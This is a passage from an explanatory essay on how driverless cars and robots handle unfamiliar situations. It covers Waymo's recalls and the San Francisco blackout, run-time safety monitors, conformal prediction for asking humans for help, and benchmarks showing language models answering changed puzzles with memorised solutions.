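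Waymo first narrowed its cars' operational design domain rather than changing their response to flooding. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. These restrictions took effect on the day of the accident, much sooner than new software could have. In May, however, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

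Waymo had a longer-lasting problem with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. From September 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a feature that made the cars get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, until Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then began to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was holding the bus up, so the car moved off to clear the way.

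The software had recognised the bus, so the failure was mainly in its response, although it also wrongly determined that the car was in the way. An update to one part of the program had made an older part dangerous.

Waymo installed a fix in November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles the following month. It knew of 12 police citations related to the fault, but no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a pupil was crossing.

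In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating why most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Both statements could be true if the first correction dealt with only one cause and later changes dealt with others. The incident that prompted NHTSA's original inquiry looked different from those in the recall. According to a letter from NHTSA, that car came out of a side street and passed a bus that had already stopped.

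### Remote assistance and the San Francisco blackout

Remote staff generally respond to a driverless car's requests for guidance instead of steering it. The Cruise crash showed that they can do little in an emergency. Contractors in Arizona were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and they saw and heard the woman being hit. But the software had already started pulling the car over without waiting for their input.

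The remote staff could still have called an ambulance, but Koopman found no sign that they did. A bystander made the call two minutes after the crash. When emergency crews arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the Arizona centre to keep the car still. Cruise first graded the crash as minor, based on what the remote staff had reported. The team managing the crisis did not confirm the dragging until 3.45 the next morning.

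A remote agent who has time to answer can still answer wrongly. In January 2026 a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus and then drove on after an agent's mistaken reply, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*, a news aggregator's summary. The software's fallback had worked, in that the car stopped and asked for help. The agent saw the scene only through the car's cameras.

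On 20 December 2025 a fire cut the power to much of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked streets. HeadTopics reports that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes and that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks remote staff for confirmation. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them.

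Suppose, to use invented figures, that a fleet of 1,000 cars has 30 remote staff, each of whom needs a minute to answer a request. On a normal day each car asks for help once an hour, so the staff receive about 17 requests a minute and can handle 30. During a blackout each moving car asks once every five minutes, so the staff at first receive 200 requests a minute. The queue grows until 850 cars are waiting in the road, because waiting cars make no new requests and the 150 still moving make only 30 a minute.

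Each car's request for confirmation is reasonable by itself, but when all the cars send one at once, a company that sets staffing levels from normal days will not have enough people to respond. More staff would help, and so would letting cars cross a dark junction without confirmation. Waymo said it would give its software information about regional power cuts so that the software could act more decisively. That reduces the queue but relies more on the software's assessment in conditions where its designers had wanted a person to check it.

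### Construction zones, and whether the repairs held

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Freeway construction zones then became the clearest test of whether it could fix a problem after an event, because the company restricted driving, changed its software and returned within a few months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates below up to June, and AutoSpies gives the October and November counts.

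| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
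| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents occur in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more incidents occur |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

The spring incidents had at least two causes. In Phoenix the software did not recognise the signs. In the Bay Area it either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards and so drove the car between the cones. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that in May his car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in pursuit, before it left the freeway.

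The June software addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down on suspicion is more useful here than in the flood, because it gives workers and the software more time. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

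It is hard to tell how well this worked. There were 13 incidents in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn, which is nearly the same rate. The number per freeway mile may still have fallen, because Waymo's fleet had grown and it had added freeway service in Miami in May and in Austin in September, but the filings do not include freeway mileage. The incidents were also concentrated on a few days, when several cars with the same software may have met the same closure, so the totals overstate the number of separate tests.

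The repair was inadequate if the autumn closures resembled those in spring, but if they were new kinds, it may have worked as intended and left other kinds untouched, as the heavy-tail argument predicts. Waymo attributed the incidents in its November recall to "unusual circumstances", while California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described a recurring problem that earlier corrections had not solved. Engineers with Waymo's data, which outsiders lack, could settle this by checking whether the June software would have avoided the autumn incidents if the lanes had been marked as they were in spring.

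The DMV cited two events. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while somebody clears debris. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan describes meeting one for the first time after moving to California. He did not know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind because the police car's swerving made it clear that he should not overtake. Software that lacks a class for "traffic break" could do the same if it had a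 general rule against passing police cars with flashing lights. It is unclear from public accounts whether the Waymo software failed to recognise the manoeuvre or recognised the police cars and passed them anyway.

The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its order lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo may still test on the freeways with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states, and on 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic. Each recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 30 November 2026). On 20 November, Waymo said it was still working on the repair for closed lanes.

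### How a low crash rate and repeated failures fit together

Waymo argues in its defence that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. Potter reports that, by the company's own calculation, they have 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries and 95 percent fewer serious ones. Waymo also claims, based on 170 million driverless miles, that its cars are 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians.

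Waymo's researchers compare its crashes per mile with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, based largely on police records. They have to adjust for minor crashes that people never report, and the result depends partly on how they do so. Their peer-reviewed 2025 comparison covered 56.7 million miles but left out freeways, so it does not measure how the cars perform there.

Some evidence comes from outside the company. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars produced far fewer liability claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). The reduction in injuries is large enough that flaws in the comparison are unlikely to explain all of it.

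Fatal crashes are harder to assess because 170 million miles is too little driving to show much about them. At the American rate for human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's report, that distance would result in about 1.9 deaths, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 16 percent chance of causing none.

Faster reactions probably account for part of Waymo's advantage. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have driven more cautiously near a school at drop-off time.

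A low average can coexist with very poor performance in rare situations. Let the human crash rate be 1 everywhere, the car's rate $r_o$ in ordinary driving and $r_u$ in unusual situations, and let $q$ be the share of miles that are unusual. The car's overall rate is

$$r = (1-q)\,r_o + q\,r_u$$

Suppose that one mile in 10,000 is unusual, and that a driverless car crashes 0.15 times as often as a person in ordinary driving but ten times as often in unusual situations. Its overall crash rate is then 0.151 times the human rate. To match the human rate overall, the car would have to crash about 8,500 times as often as a person in unusual situations. A passenger choosing between this car and a human driver should choose the car, but a construction worker beside a closed lane encounters it only in situations it handles badly.

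The crash statistics also omit most of the failures in Waymo's recalls, because driving past a school bus or into a closed lane is not a crash. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November, but this is weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. Even if nearly one in four led to a collision, 11 independent incidents would all pass without one 5 percent of the time. Incidents on the same day may not have been independent, which would make the evidence weaker.

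Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". There were 11 in 40 days, or about one in 260,000 trips at the company's pace of more than half a million trips a week. Most of those trips probably never used a freeway, so the rate per freeway trip must be higher. The total number of failures matters too. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo cars in the city tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, even though the rate per mile fell. If a fleet grows fivefold and its failure rate stays the same, a failure that used to happen once a month happens about every six days.

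## Noticing an unfamiliar situation at run time and responding to it, 2001 to 2026

Waymo dealt with floods, school buses and closed lanes one at a time, after its cars had handled them badly. Engineers have also tried to design systems that respond acceptably the first time they meet a situation nobody anticipated. Most of these designs include a *run-time monitor*, which checks during operation whether the main system is still within the conditions it was built for, and a fallback for when it is not.

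### A simple controller in reserve

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have proved safe. The complex controller normally runs the system, and a small verified program switches control to the simple one when the system approaches danger. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, writes that the combined system has the safety of the simple algorithm and the features of the complex one.

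Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting to show how a verified program can back up an unverified one. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, then quickly checks whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final result is always correct.

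A steering command is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether it is correct. Sha's switching program therefore rejects only commands that might take the system outside the region where the simple controller can keep it stable. He cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is complex and whose secondary software is based on the older 747's. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary software can handle. In Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the simple controller is just a predefined roll and pull-up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

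Suppose that a learned controller drives the delivery robot and the simple controller only brakes. At speed $v$, with braking of $b$ metres per second per second, the robot needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. The switching program accepts a command only if, after carrying it out for a tenth of a second, the robot would still be at a distance $d$ from the nearest obstacle with

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 1.5 metres per second with $b = 1$, the limit is about 1.1 metres. The program does not have to identify the obstacle or work out why the learned controller is driving towards it, so the rule works for a wardrobe, a fallen tree or anything else the laser can detect.

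The design fails when the simple controller's assumptions fail. On ice, $b$ might be 0.2 and the robot would need 5.6 metres to stop, so the program would switch 4.5 metres too late. At the flooded underpass, the laser finds no obstacle, so the condition stays true, the program never switches, and the robot drives into the water. Sha limits his guarantee to "a given fault model". *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that an operating system crash could also disable the simple controller or the switching program.

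Later versions relax some of these requirements. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that engineers need not verify the simple controller in advance if a program checks its output at run time. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception. It uses different algorithms or sensors because copies of one design share its faults, as Ariane 5's two reference units did.

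*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that neither testing nor verification can guarantee that a learned system will behave only in ways its designers anticipated, and recommends using a Simplex-style arrangement alongside them. This arrangement helps in an unanticipated situation only if the switching program measures something that reveals the danger.

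### General rules for situations nobody listed

Marron and colleagues suggest writing rules in abstract terms, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions specify which sensor data count as "not understood" and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a highway would reduce its speed, while a factory vehicle might stop at once. They illustrate such a rule with a 2011 video from Japan in which drivers who met a tsunami wave turned round and drove away.

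They add several other principles:

- **Probing.** A factory vehicle whose route is blocked by a large unknown object could nudge it to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box.
- **Self-checks.** At a robotics competition in 2015, a robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to step out of a vehicle that was still moving, began to shake and fell. It might have stayed up if its software had reacted to the movement or the shaking.
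- **Copying others.** A car in an empty lane next to a long queue should probably join the queue, because its own lane is likely to be blocked further on.
- **Asking for help.** Designers have to settle beforehand whom the machine contacts, what skills that person or machine needs, and what information to send.

Marron and colleagues ran no experiments, but a simple calculation can test slowing down and probing in the flooded underpass. Suppose the path slopes down by 10 centimetres per metre, the robot's batteries sit 15 centimetres above the ground, and its water sensor sits at 5 centimetres. The sensor gets wet half a metre into the water, and the batteries get wet one metre later. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the robot travels 0.14 metres after the sensor gets wet before the brakes act, then another 0.98 metres while braking at 1 metre per second per second. It stops about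 12 centimetres past the point where the batteries get wet. At 0.3 metres per second, it stops within 8 centimetres of where the sensor gets wet.

The robot needs both principles here. If it only slowed down, it would still drive into the water, as Waymo's car did in San Antonio, and if it probed without slowing down, it would get the sensor's warning too late. Marron and colleagues acknowledge that probing may require more equipment than a machine's normal work does. Designers who never thought of floods might not fit the sensor, though a more general check, such as for unexpected drag on the wheels, might be enough.

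The system will not apply the rule about slowing down if its camera software confidently mistakes the water for a clear path. Abstract rules let designers prepare fewer responses, but the system still has to assess the situation correctly.

Copying other vehicles is riskier than it looks, because a lorry may get through a flood that would stall the car behind it. And when a driverless car follows another with the same software, the first car's choice is not independent evidence that the way is clear.

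### Odd scenes made of familiar parts

A detector that compares single images with training data can miss a scene that is odd only because of how familiar objects are combined. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such scenes *semantic anomalies*. They cite Tesla cars that detected a stream of traffic lights behind a truck carrying unlit ones, and others that braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The software had recognised the objects correctly but treated them as working signals.

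Elhafsi and colleagues tried to catch these cases with a language model, trained on text about a far wider range of situations than a car encounters. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of objects with short descriptions, such as "near the road". They then gave the language model the list and asked it to identify anything that might cause unsafe behaviour. They tested this in a driving simulator with stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane.

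They compared it with two older detectors, SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the object detector is, and one based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how different an image looks from ordinary ones:

| Monitor | Anomalies caught, out of 50 | False alarms per check |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model given perfect descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |

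The first column flatters all four monitors. An anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any check while it was in view, but the false alarms are a rate per check. If an anomaly stayed in view for five seconds, or ten checks, a monitor that raised alarms at random 22 percent of the time would catch it with probability

$$1 - 0.78^{10} \approx 0.92$$

The language model probably did better than chance, though. The Mahalanobis detector had almost the same false-alarm rate but caught only about half the anomalies. With perfect descriptions, the language model caught all the anomalies, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on the routes that had them. Random alarms at the same 5 percent rate would catch about 40 percent of anomalies in ten checks.

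The difference between the first two rows shows that the object detector caused most of the errors. It sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. In a separate test, the language model flagged only 9 percent of the detector's errors, while SCOD flagged 80 percent with a similar rate of false alarms. A car would therefore need both kinds of monitor, and would get false alarms from both.

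In another experiment, a learned controller moved a robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. The language model flagged 86 percent of the extra objects chosen to resemble the blocks or bowls, such as a spatula with a square purple head, and 16 percent of those chosen to look different. But the flags did not predict the arm's failures well, because the arm also failed in about 30 percent of trials with no extra object, often for no clear reason.

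*Vision and Language* (2026) reports that checking an image against separate categories of hazard produces fewer false alarms than checking it against the single word "hazard". The method works best when a hazard changes the whole scene, as poor visibility does, so a small detail such as a traffic light on a truck may remain difficult.

### Buying time for a slow model

A language model may take seconds to answer. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by such models, warns that a delay for diagnosis can cause the collision it was meant to prevent. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) addressed the delay by combining a fast detector, a slower language model and a planner that allows for the time the language model takes.

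The fast detector uses a small language model to turn a description of the scene into a list of numbers $e_t$, called an *embedding*, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It compares this with stored embeddings $e_i$ from earlier, uneventful operation:

$$s_t = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

The fraction is close to 1 when two descriptions are similar, so a high $s_t$ means the scene is unlike any the robot has encountered. The researchers set the threshold so that 95 percent of ordinary scenes fall below it. The detector ran 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. A larger language model receives the scene only when the detector raises an alarm. It then assesses whether the scene is dangerous and, if so, selects which fallback to use.

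Meanwhile the planner keeps the fallbacks within reach. For a delivery drone they might be landing in a field and landing in a car park. The planner continually computes a route to each, and requires the commands $u$ for any two fallback routes $i$ and $j$ to be identical for the first $K$ steps:

$$u^i_{t+k} = u^j_{t+k} \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, \dots, K$$

$K$ is the longest time the larger model may need. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part of the routes, usually slowing down and descending, and can still reach either place when the answer arrives.

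In 500 simulated flights with a delay of up to 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the fallback that the model chose. The success rate was 23 percent for a planner that kept a fallback available but ignored the delay, and 15 percent for one that began planning only after the danger was detected. In further tests, a real drone was supposed to land on a red box. It landed on a blue box when another drone occupied the red one, and went to a holding zone when both were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, but the language model correctly classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned. These real flights show that the parts work together, but there were too few to measure how often they would fail.

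Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the fallback chosen by the language model, but not that the model will choose correctly. In written scenarios about an air taxi, the most accurate model, GPT-4 with its reasoning written out, missed 11 percent of dangerous anomalies and called for a fallback in 10 percent of harmless ones. In the hardware tests it took 19 seconds on average to respond, in which time the simulated drone, at 2.5 metres per second, would fly 47 metres. A drone can hover while it waits, but a car on a motorway cannot pause as safely.

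The fast detector also depends on its stored examples. In a driving simulator, a version that compared camera images directly gave false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary scenes when the stored images came from the same routes. When they came from other routes, the rate rose to 57 percent, because the detector reacted to streets that only looked different. According to the researchers, versions that compared written descriptions did not have this problem, though they need the descriptions to be accurate.

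### Working out fallbacks during operation

Sinha's drone could choose only among places that its designers had marked. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) instead gave the robot general descriptions of places, such as "empty flat roofs". During normal flight, a model that can interpret both text and pictures looks for places in the camera images that fit these descriptions, and the software stores their positions. A language model also lists general kinds of danger, such as high temperatures or being near a person. After an alarm, a conventional planner computes a route to one of the stored places, avoiding anything whose description is too similar to one of those dangers.

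They tested how well the method recognised danger using data that ANYmal, a four-legged robot, collected in a room under construction. A person on a ladder counted as dangerous, though a ladder alone did not. The best version of the method correctly identified 82 percent of dangerous descriptions and 98 percent of safe ones. o4-mini, a slower reasoning model, identified all the dangerous descriptions but only 70 percent of the safe ones.

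The comparison is less favourable if designers have to choose an embedding model in advance. The model that did best with ANYmal had a balanced accuracy of 90 percent there, but only 72 percent in a test with boats. Another model reached 97 percent with boats, but only 73 percent with ANYmal. The method also assumes that a short list of general dangers covers most specific ones. This is more plausible than assuming that designers can list every situation, but it could still be wrong.

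Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tried a similar approach on a real vessel, and their work is a good test of the rule "slow down and ask for help". Earlier research they cite found that an operator on shore may need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simplified scenarios. At an assumed speed of 2 metres per second, a boat travels 40 metres in 20 seconds. The fallback also has to depend on what the scene means, because stopping is sensible near a flag that signals divers in the water but may be the wrong choice beside a burning boat.

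The software draws several short routes over clear water on the camera image, and a model chooses one of them or has the boat hold its position. The operator can override it at any time with a joystick. On 40 harbour scenes, the model's choices matched people's judgement better than simple rules based only on geometry did, and kept the boat further from fires. Models that answered in under 10 seconds correctly interpreted most of what slower ones did, which suggests that the delay is becoming more manageable. In one run on the water, the whole sequence worked, from the alert to the operator's takeover.

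The design follows the International Maritime Organization's draft code, which requires an autonomous ship to detect when it has left its operational design domain, enter a fallback and notify the operator. Companies hope that one operator will supervise several vessels, but Christensen and colleagues cite a study in which operators did worse when supervising three vessels than one.

### Asking a person, and how often

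A robot that asked about everything would be useless, so it needs a rule for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system based on *conformal prediction*. This statistical method turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. A language model proposes four possible actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score. The robot keeps every option that scores above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

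To set the threshold, the designers collect *calibration cases*, for which they know the right action. For each case they calculate the error score $\kappa$, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. With $N$ cases and a permitted error rate of $\varepsilon$, they arrange the scores in ascending order and take the one in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10 percent, this is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so they take the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. With 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, both remain, and the robot asks.

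The method works because the score of a new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. The score therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the robot keeps the right option. This holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, but a worse model makes the robot ask more often.

The 90 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected. With one particular set of 99 cases, the true rate typically differs from 90 percent by about 3 percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold to be 99 percent sure of reaching their target with the set they had.

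In KnowNo's kitchen tests, with a target of 85 percent, the robot's plan was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent when it never asked for help. It asked in 67 percent of the tasks. A simpler method needed help in 81 percent to do equally well, and KnowNo with a weaker language model, tested without the robot, needed it in 86 percent. The robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks, because KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the arm carries it out. The guarantee also assumes that the model receives an accurate description of the scene and that the person answers correctly. Waymo's remote agent gave a wrong answer in January 2026, when a car had stopped behind a school bus.

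*CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model further so that fewer options pass the threshold. Its robots asked for help 48.67 percent less often than those of a comparison method, and they maintained the target rate of 95 percent in one test with missions unlike those used for calibration. The paper also demonstrates the method on a small wheeled robot in a miniature street.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

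The ranking argument requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. If the delivery robot's designers calibrate it on 99 dry mornings, the score for a flooded morning will probably be near the top of the 100 places, rather than equally likely to take any of them. The robot then discards the right action.

The average effect depends on how much the new conditions differ from the old ones. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the loss by the *total variation distance*, which is the most that any event's probability differs between the old and new conditions. If 5 percent of the robot's cases are now of a new kind and the rest are unchanged, the distance is at most 0.05, so the success rate cannot fall below 85 percent.

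A good average can hide failures in rare situations, as with Waymo's crash rate. If floods make up one case in 1,000, the robot could get every flood wrong and its overall success rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives an example from groups of language models that discuss their answers. When all the other models gave the same wrong answer, the share of a model's prediction sets that contained the right answer fell from 90 to 74 percent, although the questions had not changed. For one group of questions on which the model had low confidence, that share fell from 87 to 47 percent while the monitored average was still 76 percent.

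*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial remedy by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. The method improved results on a collection of exam questions from different subjects. It would help a robot that moved from a dry town to a wet one, but only if the designers had at least a few calibration cases with deep water.

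### The price of caution

Monitors check so often that even a small error rate adds up. If a monitor checks $f$ times a second and each check has a probability $a$ of a false alarm, the average time between false alarms is

$$\frac{1}{f \times a}$$

A monitor that makes ten checks a second with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would raise a false alarm every $1/(10 \times 0.001) = 100$ seconds on average, or 36 interruptions an hour. The language-model monitor of Elhafsi and colleagues, with a false-alarm rate of 22 percent, would raise one about every 2.3 seconds at two checks a second.

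A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift, so to average no more than one false alarm per shift, its false-alarm rate must be at most one in 288,000. Guaranteeing that rate with conformal prediction takes at least 287,999 calibration cases; with 99 cases, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1 percent. A robot could record 287,999 images in eight hours, but consecutive images are so alike that they count as far fewer independent cases.

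Waiting for two alarms in a row makes false alarms less frequent and delays the response by a tenth of a second. The improvement is limited because whatever causes a false alarm in one image is usually still there in the next. If each false alarm has an even chance of lasting until the next check, the average time between false alarms only doubles, from 100 seconds to about 200. If the errors were independent, it would increase to about 28 hours.

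Whether the interruptions are worthwhile depends on what they cost. Suppose that the delivery robot meets a dangerous unfamiliar situation once in 1,000 hours, the monitor catches 90 percent of them, and it raises 36 false alarms an hour. It then prevents 0.0009 accidents an hour, so it is worth having only if an accident is at least

$$\frac{36}{0.0009} = 40{,}000$$

times as bad as a needless stop. If each stop lasts ten seconds, that is about 111 hours of delay for each accident prevented. A company might accept this to avoid losing a robot, and certainly to avoid injuring someone.

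The calculation changes if a needless stop can do harm, as on a motorway, or if every stop requires a person. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would make 600 calls a minute, far more than the 30 remote staff in the earlier blackout example could answer. Only one alarm in 40,000 would be real. Like the officers in the missile warning centres, the staff would practise only dismissing alarms and might dismiss the real one too.

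Designers can reduce this conflict by making the first response to an alarm a minor one. In Sinha and colleagues' system, an alarm from the fast detector slows the drone, and only the larger model's answer can make it abandon its task. Even so, a detector that checks ten times a second and flags 5 percent of ordinary scenes would raise an alarm every two seconds on average if the alarms were independent. If the larger model took three seconds to answer, the drone would spend about 60 percent of its time waiting. Alarms in practice come in clusters, so the real figure would probably be lower.

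Another option is to check for physical effects that seldom occur in normal operation. The wheel-slip check that stopped the Cruise car is one example, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a robot controller that returns to a safe state when movement stalls, without diagnosing the cause. Such checks should cause few needless stops, but they react only after something has begun to go wrong. For the delivery robot, a check for drag on the wheels would be useful in shallow water at low speed but would come too late at walking pace.

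## Language models that answer the familiar version of a changed problem, 2023 to 2026

Sinha's drone and Ganai's robots relied on a language model to interpret a scene that other software had flagged as unusual. But language models can mistake a changed problem for the familiar one it resembles. After chatbots came into wide use in 2023, people noticed that some would answer an altered riddle with the solution to the original.

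Researchers test for this by taking a well-known problem that models usually solve, changing one condition so that the usual answer becomes wrong, and comparing the answers to the two versions. A model that gives the old answer to the changed problem has misassessed it. Unlike the Cruise car, which could no longer detect the pedestrian properly, the model has all the information it needs in the question.

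### The drifting boat

In a standard school problem, a boat that sails at 15 kilometres an hour in still water travels downstream from A to B for 8 hours, with a current of 3 kilometres an hour. How long does the return trip take? The boat covers $(15 + 3) \times 8 = 144$ kilometres downstream and returns at $15 - 3 = 12$ kilometres an hour, so the return trip takes 12 hours.

In the changed version, the boat spends the 8 hours *drifting* from A to B. It moves only as fast as the water, so it covers $3 \times 8 = 24$ kilometres, and the return takes $24 / 12 = 2$ hours. OpenAI's o1, a *reasoning model*, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, gave 12 hours for both versions. It made the same mistake when the question said "floating", but accounted for the change when the question used both words together.

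The example comes from *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a Chinese-language test called RoR-Bench. Seventeen people collected simple puzzles from the internet, mostly from brain-teaser blogs and sets of children's reasoning puzzles, and rewrote each one so that it looked almost the same but needed a different method. They could not just change the numbers. The test contains 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Each model tried every problem five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the text problems for four models. The last column covers 32 changed problems that have no solution, such as which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows.

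| Model | Original | Changed | Changed, no solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 10.6 |

Across all the models, the average score fell by 52 percentage points. The errors usually recurred when a model tried the same problem again. For example, o1 got 57 percent of the changed problems wrong in all five attempts. A monitor that repeated each question and checked whether the answers disagreed would miss many of these errors if the model solved the original problem every time.

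The marking may contain some errors of the same kind. Yan and colleagues had to instruct GPT-4o firmly not to question the correct answers they supplied, because otherwise it objected to the changed problems. Such errors are unlikely to account for a gap of 52 points.

### Harder mathematics and medical questions

School riddles are a narrow test, and a lower score on a changed problem could just mean that the new problem is harder. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this effect from that of treating the problem as familiar. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions, and changed each in two ways. The simple change left the original method usable, while the hard change was a similarly small edit that ruled it out. They tested 18 models without letting them run code.

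OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94 percent of the original problems, 95 percent of those with simple changes and 78 percent of those with hard changes. GPT-4o solved 67, 62 and 39 percent. Rewording alone therefore has little effect on these models' accuracy. The hard changes, however, usually made the mathematics more difficult too, so a model could notice the change and still fail.

Huang and colleagues therefore read a sample of errors on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They estimated that 40 percent of these errors by o1-mini, and 25 percent of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came from keeping an assumption or method that no longer applied. o1-mini missed about a fifth of the test problems after solving the easier version, so the estimate amounts to roughly 8 percent of the whole test. The o1-mini estimate is based on only 20 errors, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere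 from 20 to 60 percent.

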